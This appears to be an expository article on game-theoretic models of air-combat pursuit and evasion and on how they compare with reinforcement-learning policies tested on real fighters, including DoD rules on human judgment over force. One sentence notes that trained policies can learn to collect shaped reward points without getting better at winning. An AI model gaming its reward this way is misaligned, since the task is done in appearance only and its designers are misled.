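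With full information, the fighter can catch the surveillance aircraft from anywhere, though it may have to turn away first. With limited sight, a fighter that turns away risks losing sight of its target. Its turning circle is 1,600 m across, more than twice its visual range, and a full circle takes 24.5 seconds. The surveillance aircraft can fly about 2.5 km in that time, so it could be almost anywhere in an area of 20 square kilometers, of which the fighter's pilot can see only 1.5 square kilometers at once.

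Hanlon reversed the game to find out whether the fighter could keep its target in sight. In this "escape game", the surveillance aircraft tries to leave the 700 m circle and the fighter tries to keep it inside. He found a barrier only when the two aircraft flew in nearly the same direction. He concluded that the surveillance aircraft can always get out of sight unless the fighter can first catch it directly.

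After that, the theory gives no unique strategy, because the best choice depends on what the fighter's pilot believes. In Hanlon's example, the pilot assigns probability 1/2 to the hidden aircraft fleeing in a straight line after a right turn, 1/4 to it still turning right and 1/4 to it turning left. If he flies to intercept a fleeing aircraft and finds nothing, Bayes' rule raises each of the other two probabilities to 1/2. The surveillance crew can exploit these beliefs by doing something the pilot thinks unlikely. But the pilot may expect that, or choose at random, and the crew can't tell which until the fighter comes out of its turn.

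Hanlon's model leaves out the time needed to prepare a shot, since its fighter can fire in any direction as soon as the target is close enough. In the model, the surveillance aircraft does better to return to view nearly head-on than to keep running, because the region of direct capture is narrowest there. Hanlon notes a parallel with trials of unorthodox tactics, in which a fast approach could leave the fighter too little time to prepare a shot. In his model, the gap would close from 700 m to 100 m in under two seconds. He suggests changing the model to allow capture only from behind.

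The visual circle is a crude model of a sensor. Hanlon points out that it leaves out measurement errors, delays, partial information and any penalty for observing, and he thinks a model of a fight beyond visual range would need all of these. Researchers still study pursuers with limited sensing, for example in *Minimum-Time Trajectory for Escort-Assisted Evasion from a Sensing-Limited Pursuer* (2026).

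### When both sides have noisy sensors

If each player has only noisy measurements, the pursuer has to estimate where the evader is, the evader has to estimate that estimate, and so on without end. Ciletti and Starr described this regress in 1970.

Guan, Shames and Summers (2026), in *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information*, tested how much the later levels of this regress matter. They used a linear-quadratic game in which each player receives the measurement

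y = Cx + Ds + v

Here x is the state, C picks out the part of it that the sensor measures, and v is random noise. The opponent can also jam the sensor with a signal s, and D sets how strongly the jamming affects the sensor.

The pursuer first assumes that the evader does nothing. Its best strategy is then a Kalman filter, which estimates the state, followed by a linear feedback rule. The evader works out the best reply to that strategy, the pursuer works out the best reply to the evader's, and so on. Each step is an ordinary problem with one decision-maker, but the players must track more numbers each round. With n state variables, the pursuer tracks (2k − 1)n numbers in round k and the evader tracks 2kn. With four state variables, they track 4 and 8 numbers in the first round, and 60 and 64 in the eighth.

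In the test, two spacecraft maneuver in a plane, starting 100 m apart, with typical position errors of 10 m. The pursuer maneuvers to lower an average cost that grows with the distance between them, their relative speed and the pursuer's own thrust. The evader maneuvers to raise this cost, with a penalty for its own thrust.

| What the players know | Average cost to the pursuer |
|---|---|
| Exact state | 38.47 |
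| Noisy measurements, one round of replies | 107.54 |
| Noisy measurements, replies continued until they settle | 104.52 |

Noise multiplied the cost by about 2.7, while stopping after one round raised it by only 3 percent. In this example, better sensors would help the pursuer far more than deeper reasoning about what the evader believes.

The replies settled after 11 rounds. Guan and colleagues explain that the higher levels of belief become very hard to influence or observe. They found the same pattern in 1,000 randomly generated systems but have not proved that the replies always settle. When they lowered the evader's thrust penalty almost to the point where the evader could destabilize the game, the replies took 40 rounds to settle, although the cost rose only to 105.24.

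Poor sensing can also cancel an advantage in maneuverability. In one test, the pursuer could accelerate 1.5 times as hard as the evader along one axis, but its position errors on that axis were 37 m instead of 10 m. Its cost was 130.21, higher than for a pursuer with a better sensor and no advantage in acceleration. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (2026) reports that if the pursuer's sensing is poor enough, the cost can become unbounded despite its greater maneuverability. In the game of two cars, a pursuer with greater speed and sideways acceleration can always capture the evader, but only because it sees everything.

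Jamming mattered less in these tests. It raised the payoff by 0.5 percent against a pursuer that matched the evader, and by 1.3 percent against one with half the acceleration and position errors of 45 m along one axis. But the payoff included a penalty for the evader's jamming, and both sides knew exactly how well the jamming worked.

Guan and colleagues assume that both players know all the parameters of the game, including the quality of each other's sensors. Without this assumption, a player would need a separate set of beliefs for every possible value of the unknown parameter, and both players would have to start from the same probabilities. Ciletti and Starr doubted that enemies would do so, and Guan and colleagues leave the problem to future work. The strategies in Guan and colleagues' game also exclude random choices, so neither player can bluff by acting unpredictably. The payoff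 is an average cost and the game defines no target set, so it doesn't determine whether the pursuer catches the evader.

### When the opponent's aims are unclear

In a zero-sum game, a player who misjudges the opponent loses only the chance to do better than the guarantee, as the pursuer did in the 5 km example. A nonzero-sum game is more vulnerable, because each player's equilibrium strategy is the best reply to a particular opponent with particular preferences. Even if both pilots know each other's preferences, the equilibrium may not determine what either should do. Suppose two aircraft are approaching each other, and each pilot can either press on or turn away:

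| | B presses on | B turns away |
|---|---|---|
| A presses on | A 0.1, B 0.1 | A 0.8, B 0.4 |
| A turns away | A 0.4, B 0.8 | A 0.6, B 0.6 |

This table has two equilibria without random choices, and in each, one pilot presses on while the other turns away. If both pilots play for their own preferred equilibrium, both press on and get 0.1. In a third equilibrium, each presses on with probability 0.4 and gets 0.52 on average, but both press on in 16 percent of fights. This conflict can't arise in a zero-sum table, because all its saddle points have the same value and the players still get that value if they choose strategies from different ones.

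Other tables have no pure equilibrium, such as the earlier one with left and right turns. Virtanen, Karelahti and Raivio report that fewer than 1 percent of the subgames in their 2006 study lacked a unique pure equilibrium. This is a minor problem when the program looks one step ahead and solves one table per decision. Looking three steps ahead, it may have to solve up to 532,171 tables, and 1 percent of those is still about 5,300. The program's choice in any of these tables can also affect earlier stages. The percentage doesn't show where the problem tables occur, and they would matter most in evenly balanced positions, where a small difference can decide the fight.

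Karelahti criticizes the computer-guided aircraft in existing simulators for predicting the opponent's maneuvers too simply. The influence diagram game improves on their predictions only if the analyst has given the opponent the right utilities.

### When the aircraft data are wrong

A guarantee from a differential game holds only if the opponent can do no more than the model assumes. In the homicidal chauffeur game, a pursuer at 300 m/s and 9 g needs a capture radius of at least 351 m to be sure of catching an evader at 240 m/s, so a radius of 370 m ensures capture from every starting position. But if the evader can actually fly at 252 m/s, 5 percent faster, the pursuer needs a radius of 390 m, and the evader can escape from some positions where capture is guaranteed in the model.

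An analyst can allow for such errors by assuming the evader is faster and more agile than expected. The pursuer's guarantee then also holds against any weaker evader, but from fewer starting positions. With a radius of 370 m, planning for an evader at 252 m/s closes the barrier, so the pursuer loses its guarantee from most starting positions, even if the evader actually flies at 240 m/s.

More detailed aircraft models don't solve this problem. Karelahti explains that a model that fully represents rotation needs a large amount of data, which analysts can't reliably estimate for unfamiliar aircraft. A simpler "performance model" replaces the rotation equations with limits on how quickly the aircraft can respond, which are easier to estimate.

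The program Ace uses a performance model to check paths calculated with a point-mass model. It first finds an optimal path for a point mass with limits on how fast it can roll and pitch, then searches for controls that make the more detailed aircraft model follow the same path. If the two paths differ too much, the user changes the settings and tries again. The detailed model could follow the paths, which suggests that the simpler equations are good enough for planning. But the test doesn't show whether the lift, drag and thrust data are correct, and it includes either no opponent or a missile with a fixed steering rule.

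### When speed and altitude change

In the constant-speed games, an aircraft can turn forever without slowing down. Suppose instead that drag exceeds thrust by half the aircraft's weight in a level 9 g turn. A pursuer that starts at 300 m/s then loses about 4.9 m/s every second and slows to 240 m/s after about 12 seconds and 230 degrees of turn. If the evader has flown straight at 240 m/s throughout, the pursuer has lost its whole speed advantage and has to accelerate to regain it. A barrier calculated for constant speeds doesn't account for this loss.

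Assuming that the fight stays in a horizontal plane is reasonable for some encounters. Hanlon argues that a surveillance aircraft would probably fly low, where reflections from the ground or sea interfere with the fighter's radar. A fighter that dives on it may also hit the surface after lining up its shot, so the two aircraft would tend toward the same altitude. The argument is much weaker for two fighters flying well above the surface, and the optimal paths that Horie and Conway calculated for fighters used mostly vertical maneuvers.

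Wind and other random disturbances also move an aircraft off its planned path. A program that replans from the actual position can correct for small disturbances. Stochastic differential games include random disturbances in the equations of motion, but Karelahti judged that these games had been of little practical use in air combat despite their sound theory.

### When a weapon can miss

Karelahti describes a model of helicopter duels, published by Katz and Ross in 1991, in which being in the opponent's target set is dangerous but, unlike in a two-target game, doesn't end the fight at once. A player's chance of surviving there for t seconds falls exponentially:

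probability of survival = exp(−λt)

The number λ measures how dangerous the weapon is. Suppose λ is 0.2 per second for both players, and A has B in his target set for 3 seconds. If B survives, he then has A in his target set for 5 seconds. A hits B in 45 percent of such fights, B hits A in 35 percent, and both survive in 20 percent. In the two-target game, A would win all of them because he reaches a firing position first. Being first doesn't guarantee a win here because a player's chance of a hit depends on how long he can hold the position.

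The analyst has to estimate λ, which in reality changes with distance and direction, and decide how much risk a pilot should accept for a given chance of a hit.

Karelahti, Virtanen and Raivio gave pilots such a choice in a model of a missile duel. Each pilot has launched one missile and can continue to send it information about the target's position. This makes a hit more likely, but the pilot has to keep flying toward the opponent and so is less likely to survive. Each pilot decides how long to support his missile in order to maximize

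w × (probability of a hit) + (1 − w) × (probability of his own survival)

The weight w reflects the pilot's attitude to risk. In one example, a pilot who cares only about survival turns away immediately, while an opponent who weights survival and hitting the target equally supports his missile for much longer.

One method reduces the full duel, which was too hard to solve, to a game in which each pilot chooses only a support time. It calculates the probabilities from separate problems with one missile and one aircraft, then searches for a Nash equilibrium by updating each pilot's choice until neither changes. A faster version estimates the answer from solutions computed in advance. The equilibrium still assumes that each pilot knows the other's w.

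### When nobody knows how the missile steers

Many missile-avoidance models assume that the aircraft knows the missile's guidance law, the rule by which the missile steers. Karelahti's first controller had this information and planned only a short time ahead. In one example, where the aim was to delay the missile as long as possible, planning 0.56 seconds ahead delayed it by 14.05 seconds, compared with 14.64 seconds for the best possible path.

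Karelahti and Virtanen handled an unknown guidance law by giving the aircraft three possible laws and a probability for each. The program compares the missile's observed motion with what each law would produce, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and chooses the controls with the best average result. If all three laws start at 1/3 and an observation is four times as likely under one law as under either of the others, that law's probability rises to 2/3. A second such observation, if independent of the first, raises it to 8/9. In the simulated examples, the program could identify the law before the last phase of the encounter, when knowing the law matters most.

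But the method can only choose among the laws on its list. The three probabilities add up to 1, so if the missile follows some other law, the program may assign a high probability to a wrong one. The zero-sum version assumes the missile steers as well as it can, so the aircraft's guarantee covers every guidance law within the missile's physical limits. The aircraft then flies more cautiously than necessary against a simple missile.

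Identifying an unknown missile's guidance law also requires accurate measurements of the missile's motion. Karelahti left the effect of imperfect measurements on his controllers to future work, and said that the controllers would need a way to estimate the state.

### What the payoff leaves out

A payoff such as time to capture doesn't account for whether the other aircraft is hostile, whether the rules on the use of force allow a shot, or whether the pilot should leave. Hanlon discusses one reason to leave, since a fighter at low altitude may have fuel for only two or three passes. The surveillance aircraft may also have to stay in its assigned area. Both constraints affect his conclusions, but neither is in his payoff or equations. A fourth state variable could represent fuel, but with 50 points per axis the grid would have 50 times as many points.

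Some models do represent withdrawal. Kelley and Lefton ranked it as a separate outcome, and the pilot in an influence diagram game may prefer more distance when he thinks he is at a disadvantage. In these models, pilots leave because of the geometry or the risk to themselves. A real pilot may also have to leave because the mission has changed or because continuing the fight would take him across a border.

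An analyst could add uncertain identification to the model. Suppose hitting a hostile aircraft scores 1 and hitting a neutral one scores −99. Shooting then has a positive expected value only if the probability that the aircraft is hostile exceeds 99 percent. If the analyst makes the hostile target ten times as valuable, the threshold falls to about 91 percent, and the program could fire with a risk of up to about 9 percent that the aircraft is neutral. A rule against firing without positive identification prevents this, but someone still has to decide what counts as positive identification. The law of war also requires some comparisons, such as expected civilian harm against military advantage, and game theory can't supply the values for them.

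The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), requires that weapons with autonomous functions allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The people who authorize or operate these weapons must follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Most of the games, by contrast, end only with capture or a time limit.

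The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A program that steers the aircraft into a firing position but leaves the choice of target and the shot to a pilot doesn't meet that definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as the Pentagon adds AI to its weapons. In 2008, Karelahti expected automated guidance to support pilots, who can take in only so much information, and thought it unlikely to replace them completely.

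In most of these models, capture happens as soon as the state enters the target set, which leaves no time for a pilot to decide whether to fire. When the two aircraft in Hanlon's model meet head-on, the surveillance aircraft crosses the fighter's 100 m circle in at most 0.65 seconds. If the pilot needs two seconds to confirm the target and decide, the surveillance aircraft will have left the circle by then. An analyst can require the pursuer to hold the evader in the target set for two seconds before it counts as a capture. The pursuer can then force capture from fewer starting positions, and the analyst has to calculate a new barrier.

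## How do game models compare with the learned policies that now fly aircraft?

Most ways of fixing a game model's failed assumptions make the game larger and slower to solve. Reinforcement learning avoids solving the game. A program flies many simulated fights and shifts its behavior toward whatever earned more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that chooses a control for the current situation in about a millisecond. Such policies have flown a real fighter since 2022. In the few published comparisons, they have mostly beaten game models with a short look-ahead, but nobody knows how close they come to the best possible play in a realistic fight.

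### Moving the computing into training

Reinforcement learning needs a simulator and a reward, which is a number that the program receives after each decision. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward after the first decision, r₁ the reward after the next, and so on. The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If a win earns 1, γ is 0.99 and the aircraft decides every 0.4 seconds, a win 4 seconds away is worth 0.90 and a win 40 seconds away 0.37.

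An untrained policy flies almost at random and rarely wins, so a reward for winning alone teaches it very little. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way. The open simulator in *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) has separate rewards for closing in, tracking the target, altitude, speed and survival, among other things, and the user sets their weights. These rewards have the same problem as the scores in look-ahead games, since a policy can learn to collect points for good positions without getting better at winning. *A review of autonomous maneuver decision methods for unmanned combat aerial vehicle* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024) notes that the field has no common standard for designing these rewards.

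A trained policy chooses a control with one pass through a neural network, however long its training fights lasted, whereas the 2006 influence diagram game needed about half an hour per decision to look 2.1 seconds ahead. But training can be slow. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026), Lockheed Martin trained one system on a machine with 64 processors and eight graphics cards, and some of its networks took nearly a month to train. Faster simulators help. Sun and Tan's runs a one-on-one fight at 104 times real speed, so a single process can simulate more than three months of fighting in a day.

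McGrew, How and colleagues took an early step in this direction with *Air-combat strategy using approximate dynamic programming* (2010). Approximate dynamic programming keeps the backward calculation of a grid solver but replaces the grid with a function fitted to a sample of states. In flight, the program can look a short way ahead and use the fitted function to estimate how the rest of the fight will go. A program without such a function has to judge the last position it looks ahead to by geometry, and may have to search much deeper to notice the same danger.

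### Training against itself

A policy that always trains against the same opponent learns a reprisal strategy and may have no defense against others. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the policy or a second policy that is also training. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) applies self-play to two equally capable small drones. It freezes one side's policies while the other side trains, because if both learned at once, each would face an opponent that kept changing. The evader gets no reward for keeping its distance, so it has to learn evasive maneuvers only from whether it is captured or survives.

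Self-play searches for strong strategies in the same kind of game that Isaacs studied, without solving his equation. It may never settle on one, as the earlier table of left and right turns shows. A scores 4 if both aircraft turn left, 3 if both turn right, 1 if only A turns left and 2 if only B does. Suppose A starts by always turning left. B learns to turn right, then A learns to turn right, then B learns to turn left, and A returns to turning left, which restarts the cycle. A's latest policy always guarantees a score of only 1 or 2, although the value of the game is 2.5. If A instead chose at random among all its past policies, it would turn left half the time rather than the optimal quarter, and would still guarantee only 2.

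*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves that if such a sequence of best replies settles, the two final policies form a Nash equilibrium. It also shows that the sequence can fail to settle even in games where both players see everything.

Exploitability is a standard measure of distance from equilibrium. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the amount each player could gain by switching to a best reply, averaged over the players. If A always turns right and B always turns left, A could gain 2 and B could gain nothing, so the exploitability is 1. At the equilibrium it is 0. The paper also cites a proof that one type of training with an added regularizing term gets close to an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, in a time that grows polynomially with the number of states. Two point-mass aircraft have far too many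 states for the proof to be of practical use.

In linear games, learning can recover the kind of rule that game theory provides. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) describes a spacecraft pursuit in which the program learned the matrix that multiplies the state in the pursuer's feedback rule, without being given the matrices in the equations of motion.

### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

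The best-known test of these methods began in a simulator. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, runs Air Combat Evolution, a program to build trust in autonomous air combat. It started with dogfights because pilots must master basic maneuvers before flying more complicated missions, as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, which ended in 2020, software from several teams flew identical simulated F-16s, armed only with cannons, in one-on-one fights.

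Heron Systems won the tournament, and *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that its program then beat an expert human pilot. Lockheed Martin came second. Its system had an aggressive policy, a conservative policy and a policy for gaining a "control zone", and another network chose between them at each moment. The system trained against scripted opponents first and then against itself. Pierron and Lahire report that Lockheed's system beat an Air Force weapons instructor 5–0. These results are strong evidence about close fights with complete information, since Lockheed's system trained with full knowledge of the opponent's state.

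The flights that followed used the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, AI agents flew it in 12 flight tests between December 1 and 16, 2022. The opponents at that stage were simulated. In 2023 and 2024, the agents flew within visual range against an F-16 with a human pilot (Bailey, 2026). In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode along at more than 550 miles per hour while the AI pursued a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

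In those dogfights, the AI flew the aircraft but human operators locked on to the targets, an Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*). A test pilot's paper, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reports that the program fixed in advance what the agents could observe, which controls they had, what task they flew and how they trained. The agents also received no data from real sensors and faced no uncooperative opponents. DARPA concludes from the flights that an AI agent can pilot a fighter in a dogfight. That conclusion is well supported, but it does not cover whether the agent can win.

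In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that one of its AI agents had flown missile-evasion maneuvers on the X-62A, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI* (2026). In April, the aircraft intercepted a crewed T-38 jet trainer 27 times in eight flights, by Lockheed Martin's count. The Air Force announced these tests on August 4. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026), the main advance was that the agent worked from live infrared data instead of mostly simulated inputs. This time the agent itself also locked on to the target.

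The 27 intercepts show that an agent can repeatedly get from a real sensor to a completed maneuver, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would do in a duel. The Air Force's account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026), reports no failed attempts and does not mention whether the T-38 tried to escape. In game terms, intercepting an aircraft that doesn't evade is an optimal control problem with one decision-maker. Parallel tests on the X-62A covered human control more directly by checking software rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators.

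DARPA (2026) reported on July 16 that an AI agent was flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with a kit from the VENOM program. The kit connects to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can switch between human and AI control. DARPA presents the flights as a test of this equipment and publishes no scores for the agent.

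### Where learning has the advantage

A reinforcement learning program can use equations too complex to solve as a game, because it only has to run them. Sun and Tan's simulator includes full rotational dynamics, radar, a limited number of missiles and aircraft of different types, and it still runs ten-against-ten fights at about 22 times real speed. Each of these features would add state variables to a barrier calculation.

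Learned policies can also work without seeing the full state. In one study that Pierron and Lahire describe, the aircraft has a forward-facing radar whose errors grow with distance, and the network's memory lets it combine successive observations. The designers did not have to specify what each pilot believes about the other's beliefs. In Hanlon's game, the theory gave no unique strategy once the surveillance aircraft was out of sight. A learned policy always chooses an action in such a position, though there is no guarantee that the action is good. Yang, Shen and colleagues argue more generally, in *A review of reinforcement learning approaches for pursuit-evasion games*, that methods based on differential games often do poorly in nonlinear systems and against opponents whose behavior is very uncertain.

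### Direct comparisons

The clearest direct comparison is by Luo and colleagues, who tested a matrix game, a look-ahead program that solves a table of scores, against a learned policy. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. The program and the policy both flew one-on-one fights from fixed starting situations.

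| | Matrix game | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Own aircraft fired | 25.6% | 87.3% |
| Opponent fired | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| Own aircraft survived | 37.0% | 92.9% |
| Opponent survived | 58.2% | 6.2% |
| Average length of a fight | 259 steps | 153 steps |
| Time per decision | 82 ms | 0.78 ms |

The learned policy was far better than the matrix game at surviving and winning, and it made decisions about 100 times faster. Training it took about 106 hours, enough time for the matrix game to make 4.7 million decisions.

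The speed difference probably mattered less than it seems, because a program that decides every 0.6 seconds, like the South Korean one, usually has time for an 82-millisecond calculation. The survival figures suggest that the matrix game did worse because its look-ahead was poor at keeping its aircraft alive over a whole fight. It lost its aircraft in 63 percent of fights, although its opponent fired in only about 1 percent. Most of those aircraft must have been lost some other way, perhaps by flying into the ground, as one of Bergdahl's did. A better scoring rule or a longer horizon might have narrowed the gap, but a policy trained over whole fights gets that kind of foresight without a search.

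The results were much closer in a second comparison. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) tested several methods on simulated missions for an unmanned aircraft, with 50 runs each. A program that computed a Nash equilibrium succeeded 77 percent of the time, a standard learning method 64 percent, and the paper's improved version of that method 80 percent. Chance alone could easily produce a three-point gap in 50 runs. The 77 percent figure also can't be a simple count of successes, since it would mean 38.5 out of 50. The improved version exposed the aircraft to detection less often, an average of 1.15 times against 1.41 for the Nash program.

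In *Autonomous Decision Making for UAV Cooperative Pursuit-Evasion Game with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a learned pursuer held a dominant position throughout its chase of a drone that used a matrix game. But the pursuer had trained against the same matrix game, so it could have learned patterns in that program's choices. The South Korean team's counter-greedy program had already shown that an opponent can exploit a look-ahead game if it knows how the game chooses maneuvers.

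All three comparisons use simplified games as the opponent or the baseline. None tests a learned policy against the true solution of a differential game between realistic fighters. No such test seems to exist, because nobody has computed that solution. *Skirmish-Level Tactics via Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Von Moll, 2022) describes how learned controllers compare with equilibrium play as "generally unknown".

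### A solved game as a yardstick

Small games do have known solutions, which can reveal things about a learned policy that its win rate can't. When the two identical fighters meet head-on, the pursuer can force capture from less than about 2,700 m. If a test spreads its starting distances evenly between 1,000 and 5,000 m, a perfect pursuer beats a perfect evader about 42.5 percent of the time. A learned pursuer that wins 80 percent has therefore met an evader that makes mistakes, and the pursuer's own quality is still unknown. The barrier also shows which policy made a mistake in a single fight. If the evader is caught from 2,800 m, the evader made one, and if it escapes from 2,600 m, the pursuer did.

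*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a similar check on two identical cars with limited turning ability. The attacker has to reach a target area before the defender catches it, and since the target doesn't move, the game needs six state variables instead of three. The researchers ran the learned policies from every combination of 15 values of each variable, about 11.4 million starts. They then kept the attacker's policy fixed and let the defender try other sequences of actions. Some of these beat the attacker from positions where it had seemed safe against the learned defender, so the learned policy may not have been optimal.

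Networks that approximate the value of a game can make similar errors. According to *MADR* (2025), these errors compound as the game gets longer, which mostly hurts the pursuer.

Game models are also easier to explain and, in small games, can guarantee an outcome. With the influence diagrams of Virtanen and colleagues, a pilot can trace a choice back to a probability or a weight and disagree with it. Luo and colleagues list poor explainability among the weaknesses of reinforcement learning. Lockheed's design helps somewhat, because an observer can see whether the aggressive or the conservative policy is in control, but not why the network picked it. In a solved game, a pursuer that starts inside the barrier is certain to capture any evader that fits the model. Test flights and simulated wins are evidence only about the opponents that a learned policy has met.

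Von Moll also notes that when a game's solution can be written as a formula, an aircraft can evaluate it on board in real time. Learned policies are therefore faster than numerical search, but they lose that advantage in the few games that have such formulas.

### What the surveys list as unsolved

Pierron and Lahire group the open problems under sensing, variety of scenarios, communication and computing. Of the 22 studies they compare, 11 don't model radar. Many of the fights are between identical aircraft, and many programs rely on constant communication between teammates, which jamming or deliberate radio silence would prevent. Only six of the 22 have public code, so outsiders can't easily check the rest.

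*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) argues that a policy keeps more of its training when it moves to a real aircraft if the simulator reproduces the aircraft, sensors and weapons more accurately. But the performance of military radars is usually classified, so open research can't reproduce it. Game models have the same difficulty with data on unfamiliar aircraft. A policy trained on the wrong lift and drag figures learns to fight with or against aircraft that perform differently from the real ones.

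There is little evidence on how learned policies handle unfamiliar conditions, and it is not very encouraging. Sun and Tan trained a policy only on the F-16 and then let it fly four other fighters without retraining. It won 45.5 percent of its fights on average, with help from each aircraft's own flight controller, which translated the policy's commands into control movements. An opponent whose tactics never appeared in training is a harder test than a change of aircraft, and self-play does not ensure good performance against such an opponent unless the training has come close to an equilibrium.

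Beyond visual range, these problems occur together. Each side sees little of the other, missiles take time to arrive, and game theory may guarantee no more than a draw. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI-flown mock dogfights within visual range as routine and longer-range combat as the next step. James Valpiani, who was managing the DARPA work when the VENOM flights became public, said that AI could help people handle the complexity of such fights, but that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI" in real warfare. DARPA's *AIR* program is meant to address those questions in fights with several aircraft per side, first using piloted F-16s and later an uncrewed aircraft.
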